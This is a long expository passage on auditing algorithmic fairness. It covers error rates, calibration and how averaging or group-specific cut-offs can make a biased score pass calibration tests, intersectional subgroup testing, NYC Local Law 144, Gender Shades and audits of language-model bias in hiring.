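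Suppose a group has 1,000 defendants who would not commit a violent crime, and the court detains 400 of them, for a false positive rate of 40%. Police then arrest another 1,000 low-risk people, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. If the other group's rate was already 20%, the system now passes, even though the same 400 people are in jail and 1,000 more have been arrested. A developer could also lower the rate by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people (see the next section).

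An auditor should ask for the number of wrongly detained people as well as the rate, and check whether arrest or charging practices changed during the period. If the rate fell only because the denominator grew, the system has not improved.

### One threshold, different error rates

The drug-law example is a case of infra-marginality, which also made precision hard to interpret in the lending example. Like precision, error rates depend on both the threshold and how many of a group's members fall at each level of risk.

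Medical screening is a less contentious example than criminal justice. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors estimated diabetes risk from the age, weight, height and race of about 15,000 American adults. In the data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. These false positive rates are unequal even though the same risk threshold applies to every patient. To equalise them, doctors would have to deny tests to some Asian Americans whose risk justifies one, give unnecessary tests to some White Americans, or do both.

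The revised paper includes a proof that, for almost every possible set of risk distributions, the threshold that is best for each individual produces unequal false positive rates. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the benefits and drawbacks, and that the decision-maker can treat each person separately, without a limited budget. These assumptions are more realistic for a cheap blood test than for decisions about jail.

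Corbett-Davies and Goel's 2018 paper applies the argument to Broward County, using defendants' estimated risk of arrest for a violent offence. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. The calculation starts with a court that detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, which amounts to accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had shown that the least costly way to equalise false positive rates is to give each group its own threshold. In Broward County those thresholds would be 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the 2018 paper reverses the two figures, but the discussion that follows makes sense only in this order.)

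The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk, and still pass the test. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups. White defendants face too strict a standard, and Black communities may suffer more violence, since people often commit violent crimes against members of their own community. The second claim depends on accepting 25% as the right threshold. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% benefit from release, and someone who gives defendants' liberty more weight would choose a higher threshold for everyone.

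The Broward data also weaken the argument that unequal error rates reveal poor information about a group. A common measure of predictive power is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Better data might have reduced errors for everyone, but there was no sign that the model's information was less useful for Black defendants.

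### Who bears the errors

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a class. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and ten that deserve a B, and the second has ten that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the paper deserved an A. The teacher gives ten Bs in the first section, two of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. Students who deserved an A therefore got a B 10% of the time in the first section and 40% of the time in the second.

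Long thinks a student in the second section has no reason to prefer the first, because a B is equally reliable in both. If the teacher graded the first section more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them wrong, its false positive rate would still be only 15%. An auditor who compared the rates would wrongly conclude that the teacher was treating the second section worse.

The example shows that a gap in error rates can point to the wrong group, but not what caused the gap. If the teacher grades every paper by the same rubric, A papers in the second section can get more Bs only if they score lower on it. The lower scores may reflect real differences, or the rubric may undervalue a kind of good work that is more common in that section. In court, the equivalent question is why people who won't reoffend look riskier in one group than in the other.

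In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) thinks unequal error rates give decision-makers a reason to investigate that question. She accepts that different base rates can produce the gap and that the gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. But it shows who is harmed by the system's mistakes. In the COMPAS data that ProPublica analysed, Black defendants made up 55% of those with no new arrest but 70% of those COMPAS wrongly flagged (805 of 1,154). Long also accepts that such numbers can matter indirectly, because each unnecessary detention may do more damage in a community that already has many. That could justify a higher threshold there.

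An investigation might find that the labels are wrong. Suppose police arrest half of all reoffenders from one group and 40% from another, and a court detains anyone whose chance of rearrest is above 25%. That threshold means a 50% chance of reoffending in the first group and 62.5% in the second. The court appears to apply one standard but is stricter with the group that police catch more often. Equalising the false positive rates would not reliably fix this, because the test relies on the same arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes instead, since researchers believe that policing practices distort those records less.

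Even accurate labels might reflect past mistreatment. Hellman gives the example of Black students who left school early because their schools were bad. If leaving school early predicts reoffending, a court that uses it to assess risk will treat these people worse because others treated them unfairly before. She calls this *compounding injustice* and thinks it should make decision-makers hesitate to use the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helps explain group differences in reoffending, but they deny that this makes individual risk estimates inaccurate or that altering scores to equalise error rates would improve policy.

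Hellman's main remedy is also to improve accuracy rather than equalise error rates. She would let a model use race to determine which other facts are relevant. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, and a model that cannot use race would count it against both.

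## Checking a system with calibrated scores

The lender in the first section had calibrated scores that were badly wrong for one district, and a developer can produce such scores on purpose. Calibration is still an attractive test given Hellman's preference for accurate predictions, because the test compares scores with what happened to the people who received them. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that criminologists typically check calibration when they develop or audit a risk score.

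### Averaging

Pleiss and colleagues kept scores calibrated by replacing randomly chosen ones with the group's average. A developer can do the same with any set of people whose risks differ. If $n$ people have risks $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, each of them gets the score

$$s = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}$$

The score stays calibrated, but nobody can tell from it which members of the set are low-risk. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a way to discriminate against the qualified members of a group. Such scores are calibrated within each group if the set lies within one group or has the same average risk in every group.

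The weaker version of the test requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, so higher scores don't have to mean higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a developer could subtract every person's true risk from 100%, use the results as scores, and still pass.

The averaging method can be used for *redlining*, the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of the neighbourhood they live in. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers can base its scores on postcodes alone and ignore incomes and credit histories. The scores will be calibrated by race if Black and white people in the same postcode default equally often.

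Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose score is above 20%, where the score is now the chance of default. In the South district, half the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 55% risk, so the average is 30%. In the North district, half have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, so the average is 10%. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In the first group, 90% live in the South, and in the second, 90% live in the North.

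| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| South, 5% risk | 450 | 50 |
| South, 55% risk | 450 | 50 |
| North, 5% risk | 50 | 450 |
| North, 15% risk | 50 | 450 |
| **Approved using individual risks** | **550** | **950** |
| **Approved using district averages** | **100** | **900** |

If the bank switches from individual risks to district averages, approvals fall from 550 to 100 in the first group and from 950 to 900 in the second. Yet in both groups, applicants with a score of 30% have a 30% default rate, and those with a score of 10% have a 10% default rate. Testing each district separately would not reveal a problem either. The scores are wrong only for subgroups that the bank has chosen not to distinguish, such as South applicants with steady incomes and little debt, who have a score of 30% but a risk of 5%.

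The bank now refuses 500 people with a 5% risk while lending to 500 people with a 15% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the lost profit as evidence of discrimination, but a bank could also end up making these decisions by trying to save effort. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender whose algorithm learns mainly about richer communities, where better predictions earn more money, and predicts the same low chance of repaying for everyone in a poor community.

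Yeom and Tschantz (2018) point out in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that applying a threshold to calibrated scores can enlarge a difference between groups by any amount. In the example, the groups' average risks are 28% and 12%, a gap of 16 percentage points, but their approval rates are 80 points apart. Averaging accounts for only part of the increase, since the approval gap would still be 40 points if the bank used individual risks.

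### Measuring the lost information

An auditor can look for averaging by measuring how well the scores separate people who default from people who don't. The usual measure, used for defendants in the previous section, is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. When the bank switches to district averages, the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.54 in the first group and from 0.71 to 0.59 in the second.

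No particular AUC counts as a pass, because some outcomes are hard to predict even with good data. The auditor should train a second model on everything the bank knows about its applicants and see whether it predicts repayment much better than the first. This requires repayment records from before the bank stopped lending in the South. The bank won't have these records if it never lent there, and it can't supply the features for a better model if it never collected income data.

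Averaging can also help a system pass a test of error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrate this with the Broward County data and the same 25% threshold for detention. They grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set the set's average risk. Because the average for all Black defendants was 21%, this moved more and more people below the threshold, and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. The Black defendants still above the threshold at that point were "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

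The same method could favour white defendants. Their average risk was 12%, so a court that gave them all that score would detain none. Averaging helps or harms a group depending on whether its average falls below or above the threshold.

### Different cut-offs behind the same label

Many systems report scores as "low", "medium" or "high". Researchers call these scores *coarsened* because some of the detail has been removed. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a developer can hide a double standard by using different cut-offs for different groups so that the coarsened scores are calibrated.

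Suppose a court detains every defendant labelled "high". Two groups each have 1,000 defendants, with the following risks of reoffending:

| Label | First group | Second group | Share who reoffend in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 people at 50% | 100 people at 70%, 100 at 30% | 50% |
| Medium | 100 people at 30%, 100 at 10% | 200 people at 20% | 20% |
| Low | 600 people at 5% | 600 people at 5% | 5% |

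The cut-off for "high" could be 40% in the first group and 25% in the second. The court would then release people with a 30% risk in the first group but detain those with the same risk in the second. People with the same label would still reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The court would also satisfy demographic parity and equal error rates, because it would detain 200 people from each group, half of them wrongly, and both groups have a base rate of 17%.

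If the court used a 40% cut-off for everyone, the only people labelled "high" in the second group would be the 100 with a 70% risk. People labelled "high" would then have a 70% chance of reoffending in that group and a 50% chance in the first. Treating equal risks equally would therefore make the court fail the calibration test. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that this usually happens when a system has few labels and the groups' risks are distributed differently, for much the same reason as infra-marginality. With only two labels, calibration amounts to equal precision for people labelled "high" and an equivalent condition for people labelled "low".

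An auditor should ask for the scores used to assign the labels and the cut-offs the developer used for each group. If the cut-offs match, the auditor still needs to check whether the scores are averages.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

A developer who uses detailed scores and the same threshold for everyone can still mistreat a group by predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in American health care. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and more appointments with their doctors. The industry estimates that such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

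The researchers studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care the next year.

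| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found the scores well calibrated by race. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Diagnosis counts can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

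The two findings are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes toward Black patients. Since the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs.

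Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the bias by replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could have as data in advance, so it probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve.

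The researchers also trained new models on different labels, which gives a more realistic estimate. Black patients made up 14.1% of the people scored above the 97th percentile when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would do worse with the chronic-conditions model.

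Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

Later work looks for ways to catch a bad label before a hospital starts using the algorithm. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) recommends that the developer and the health system ask what the label measures and for whom, then test calibration against clinical records as well as insurance claims. It also recommends that they keep reporting who enrols, because some patients may be less able than others to take up a place. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) warns that the algorithm would have passed conventional validity checks, since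 cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem. It reports that the tool could identify the least biased of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions) using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. A hospital could then compare labels with little data, but someone would still have to suggest a better label and collect data on it.

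### Calibration as a by-product of accuracy

Developers often achieve calibration without trying. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study models that developers train only to make accurate predictions, with no fairness requirement. Let $L$ be the average squared error of a score $S$, and let $L^*$ be the error of the best possible score, which uses all the available features and the person's group. Their proof implies that

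$$E\,\bigl|\,S - P(Y=1 \mid S, A)\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{L - L^*}$$

The left-hand side is the calibration gap, the average difference between a score and how often the outcome occurs among people in the same group with that score. It can't exceed the typical difference between a person's score and the best possible score for that person, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. If a score's squared error is 0.0004 above the minimum, the calibration gap is at most 2 percentage points.

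The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share $q$ of the population, the bound is $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as large as for the whole population, so for a group that makes up 1% it rises from 2 points to 20. Liu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no learning method can do substantially better with the same amount of data.

The bound also allows calibrated scores to be inaccurate, even though accurate scores must be nearly calibrated. For example, the redlining bank's district averages have a calibration gap of zero because the errors in each district cancel exactly, but their squared error is 0.0325 above the minimum.

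According to Liu and colleagues, ordinary training will produce calibrated scores if the model is flexible enough, the developer has enough data, and the available features roughly indicate a person's group. They tested the theory on income data for 48,842 people and data on 7,214 defendants from Broward County. Simple models came fairly close to calibration for many groups at once, including groups defined by arbitrary combinations of features.

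A risk score can be misleading when the model lacks information about group membership. COMPAS, the risk score from the first section, did not take sex into account, although women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people in Broward County with a score of 7, women reoffended less than 50% of the time and men more than 60%. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would have been too harsh on women. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this.

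A calibration test can reveal a serious problem if a system fails it, but passing may show only that the developer trained the model competently. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair if it had enough data. In the hospital case, more data would only have improved the system's predictions of cost.

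### Whether fairness requires calibration

Every fair system may have to be calibrated, even if unfair systems can be calibrated too. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends this possibility with an example about coins. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

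| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

No other algorithm could be expected to predict as well, and this one ignores which room people are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, including demographic parity and equal error rates, even though the base rates are equal. He concludes that none of those ten can be necessary for fairness. The algorithm does satisfy the remaining criterion, calibration within groups, so the example does not rule that one out.

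Hedden's positive reason for requiring calibration resembles the one in the first section. If the same score is different evidence for a man than for a woman, relying on it would seem to mean treating people differently because of their sex. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and he accepts that failing one of the other tests can be evidence that something is wrong.

The coin example is a stronger argument against the other tests than for calibration. The algorithm reads each coin's true chance of landing heads from a label, so its scores are calibrated for any group we could choose. A bank has no such labels and must decide which facts about an applicant to use, and that decision made redlining possible.

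*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2021) argues that the answer depends on how people use the scores. Loi and Heitz count a practice as unfair if it is discriminatory, which usually means that it leaves members of a socially important group worse off. In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates their chance of enjoying each film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping it is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance is above 50%. Ann's scores are correct, so she gains an average of 0.25 per film if the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Bob's scores are wrong because the service is miscalibrated for men, so he gains less by watching some films he will probably dislike and skipping others he would probably enjoy. Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

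In their second case, a judge labels prisoners "high risk" or "low risk", using different cut-offs for men and women to equalise the error rates. The labels are not calibrated, but Loi and Heitz argue that the judge doesn't discriminate, because the only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend, and this happens to both sexes at the same rate.

That conclusion depends on whom we include in the average. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 20% for both groups. The judge wrongly keeps 8 of every 100 men in prison and 12 of every 100 women. The average harm is equal among people who would not reoffend, but it is higher for women when we include everyone.

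In the film example, Bob needs more than calibration. If the service gave him a score of 50% for every film, his scores would be calibrated, since he would enjoy half of the films. But he could not tell which half, and he would gain nothing on average whether he watched them all or skipped them all.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the claim that calibrated scores have the same value as evidence for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and the same score can correspond to a different frequency in each. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups of people all have a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how often it occurs:

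| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| **All** | **92.5%** | **67.5%** | **80%** |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by every combination of race and age, but not by sex. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Calibration by race gives us no reason to prefer 80%.

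Testing more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor we could define a group of the people it gets wrong. Hu makes this point about multicalibration, which requires calibration in a large collection of subgroups. She adds that if we knew how to find the right group for each person, we could look up how often the outcome occurs in that group and wouldn't need calibration to reassure us about the score.

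A defender of calibration could reply that it protects groups, not individuals. Hu thinks this is "cold comfort" to someone whose own score is misleading. Hedden's version of the claim is that calibration protects individuals from being treated unfairly because of their group membership. Hu answers that statistics alone can't establish that group membership is the cause. If Emily's score is too high, we can't tell from the table whether that is because she is a woman, because she is a young white woman, or because of something else about her.

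Hu's objection undermines a passed test more than a failed one. She accepts that when scores are miscalibrated for some group, at least two people with the same score must have different chances of the outcome. She also leaves room for using calibration as a prompt for further investigation. In her example, the 25-point gap between men and women would be a good reason to investigate, but an auditor who tested only race and age would miss it.

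## Checking combinations of protected attributes

In Hu's example, the score passed tests by race, by age and by both together, but failed the test by sex. An auditor could respond by testing every protected attribute. A *marginal test* checks one attribute at a time, and a system can pass the marginal test for every attribute while excluding everyone with a particular combination of them.

*Fairness gerrymandering* means passing every fairness test on individual protected attributes while failing badly on a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* gives the standard example. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system accepts only the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes, but it rejects every Black woman. If half the people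 in each of the four subgroups are qualified, the system also has a true positive rate of 50% for each race and each sex.

The system also has to reject every white man, which would be an expensive way to exclude Black women. The cost is lower when the excluded subgroup is small. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, a tenth of them Black:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
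| Black women | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Black men | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| White women | 450 | 200 | 44.4% |
| White men | 450 | 160 | 35.6% |

The lender approves exactly 40% of women, of men, of Black applicants and of white applicants. Compared with a lender that approves 40% of every subgroup, it gives 20 fewer loans to Black women and 20 more to Black men, and 20 fewer to white men and 20 more to white women. As a result, approval rates differ by 80 percentage points between Black women and Black men, and by about nine points between white women and white men. Such a pattern can arise without anyone planning it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they used standard machine-learning methods on real data.

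### Why testing every pair is not enough

An auditor who tested race and sex together would catch this lender. But the same method can hide discrimination that involves more attributes. Let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be independent attributes, each equal to 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. The system accepts a person if an even number of their attributes equal 1.

Take any group defined by fewer than $k$ attributes. The definition leaves out at least one attribute, $A_j$. Now fix the values of all the others. If an even number of them equal 1, the system accepts people with $A_j=0$, and if an odd number do, it accepts people with $A_j=1$. Either way it accepts half, because $A_j$ is independent of the rest and evenly split. This is true for every way of fixing the other attributes, so it is true of the whole group:

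$$P(D=1 \mid \text{the values of any } m < k \text{ attributes}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A group defined by all $k$ attributes, however, has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100%. With two attributes, this is the example from Kearns and colleagues with the accepted and rejected subgroups swapped. With race, sex and age, the system makes these decisions:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Accepted | Rejected |
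| White women | Rejected | Accepted |
| Black men | Rejected | Accepted |
| Black women | Accepted | Rejected |

Black women, women over 40, and Black people over 40 each have an acceptance rate of 50%. Only a test of all three attributes together reveals that the system rejects every Black woman over 40. With ten attributes, an auditor could test all 58,024 groups defined by one to nine of them and find an acceptance rate of exactly 50% in each, even though the system rejects everyone in half of the 1,024 groups defined by all ten.

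Nobody is likely to use this rule, and real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split, but the proof shows that passing at one level of detail doesn't guarantee passing at the next. An auditor therefore has to test the full combinations directly or use an algorithm that searches for badly treated subgroups.

### Calibration and error rates

The problem is not limited to acceptance rates. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves that a score can satisfy calibration or equal error rates for two ways of dividing people and fail for their intersections. His example for calibration has seven people. One white man has a score of zero and does not have the outcome. The other six all have a score of two-thirds:

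| | People with a score of two-thirds | Of whom have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2 | 1 |
| Black women | 1 | 1 |
| White men | 1 | 1 |
| White women | 2 | 1 |

Two out of three men with this score have the outcome, and the same is true of women, Black people and white people, so the score is calibrated by race and by sex. But it is too low for the Black woman and too high for Black men and white women. The error hurts her if the outcome is repaying a loan but helps her if it is reoffending. Stewart stresses that belonging to two disadvantaged groups can sometimes bring better treatment.

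Calibration for all four combinations does guarantee calibration for each race and each sex, because the men with a given score are the Black men and white men with that score. The same is true of equal error rates. This is a good reason to start with the combinations, though Stewart warns that the requirement also rules out some scores that are fair by race and by sex. A developer can always meet the calibration requirement badly, though, by giving everyone in each combination that combination's base rate, which is the averaging method from the previous section.

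### The legal origin

American courts faced this problem before computer scientists did. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and according to Stewart, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal district court said they could allege race or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, even though those women were white. It feared that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

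The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case central to her 1989 article *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, which introduced the term *intersectionality*. She argued that courts tested for sex discrimination by looking at white women's experience and for race discrimination by looking at Black men's. An employer that treated both groups well could therefore mistreat Black women without failing either test.

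Later courts have accepted claims that combine protected attributes. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. It relied partly on *Phillips*, reasoning that if the law protects women with young children, it must also protect Black women. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), another appeals court held that a law school could not defeat an Asian woman's claim by showing that it had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020) extended the principle to women over 40.

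Even so, some judges have worried about the number of possible combinations. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court limited combined claims to two characteristics. Under that limit, the three-attribute system above would be lawful in every comparison a plaintiff could make.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to report on combinations. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in the same set of categories to get an *impact ratio*. If the lender with 1,000 applicants were an employer, its ratios would be 1 for both sexes and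 both races, but it would also have to publish a ratio of zero for Black women.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could include the subgroups that are easiest to exclude unnoticed. The law also doesn't cover age or disability. The three-attribute system would get a perfect report because it selects 50% of every combination of race and sex.

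DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one possible violation among 32 companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 that the department had missed.

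*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has more capacity to do so than before. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and tells companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Until the department checks employers' audits more carefully, the reliability of a published impact ratio will depend on the auditor the employer hired.

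### Evidence from face analysis

The best-known audit of combinations is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs had these error rates:

| | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
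|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Separate tests for sex and skin colour would have detected part of this result. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men, and 22.4% of darker-skinned people and 3.2% of lighter-skinned people, so it would have failed both tests. But the tests would not have shown how large the worst error rate was or who experienced it. Face++, for example, did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so its entire skin-colour gap came from women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it states that separate analyses of sex and race could not have detected the result.

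In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. It was 31% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not tested. Public criticism of the first three companies had apparently not prompted these two competitors to make similar improvements.

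### Evidence from language models

Hiring audits have found that language models sometimes treat an unexpected subgroup worst. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three models to match résumés to job descriptions in nine occupations, changing only the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured men's names in 52% of tests and women's names in 11%. But among names associated with Black people, they favoured women's names in 67% of tests and men's in 15%. An auditor who tested only for sex would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Black applicants.

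A 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models tended to give women higher scores than similar men and gave Black men lower scores than other equally qualified candidates. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the effect is out of date, but both studies found that Black men fared worst.

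Results from question-answering tests are less consistent. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models, including Llama 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one question, security staff at a store are talking to a white dentist and a Latino taxi driver, and the model must identify who was not involved in theft. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds that the police found stolen goods on the dentist.

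When the text did not give the answer, five of the six models correctly declined to choose at least 99% of the time on questions that combined race and gender, while Llama 3 did so 24% of the time. On questions that combined race and social class, the same five models were right 82–91% of the time. When the text did give the answer, all six models answered race-and-class questions correctly more often if the answer fitted a stereotype (72–80%) than if it contradicted one (58–67%).

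For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern in five of the six models. This finding needs checking because, for all six models, the reported accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype matches the score on a separate measure of bias to two decimal places. The two measures have different formulas, so a copying error seems more likely than coincidence.

Their study also shows how a summary measure can hide a badly treated subgroup. One of their fairness metrics multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the data and reports the largest result. A subgroup that makes up 2% of the data can't score above 0.02, however badly the model treats it. The metric never exceeded 0.03 in the study, but such low scores don't rule out large gaps for small subgroups. A second metric, which compares subgroups directly, was often infinite because some subgroup never received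 the favourable answer. An auditor should look at each subgroup's rate of favourable answers before relying on either metric.

### What counts as an intersectional effect

Crenshaw wrote that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Many audits of language models use a weaker criterion, under which an effect is intersectional if people with a combination of attributes fare worse than people with only one of them. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that two completely separate biases can meet this criterion.

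In their example, a model rates people on anxiety and depression. It gives women three extra points for anxiety and Muslims four extra points for depression. If the model adds these effects, a Muslim woman's scores move a distance of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ from the starting point. This is more than the 3 or 4 from either attribute alone, so the usual criterion flags Muslim women even though the model has no additional effect specific to them. When two effects are equally large, the criterion flags their combination if the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. It can also miss a real interaction if the separate effects partly cancel out.

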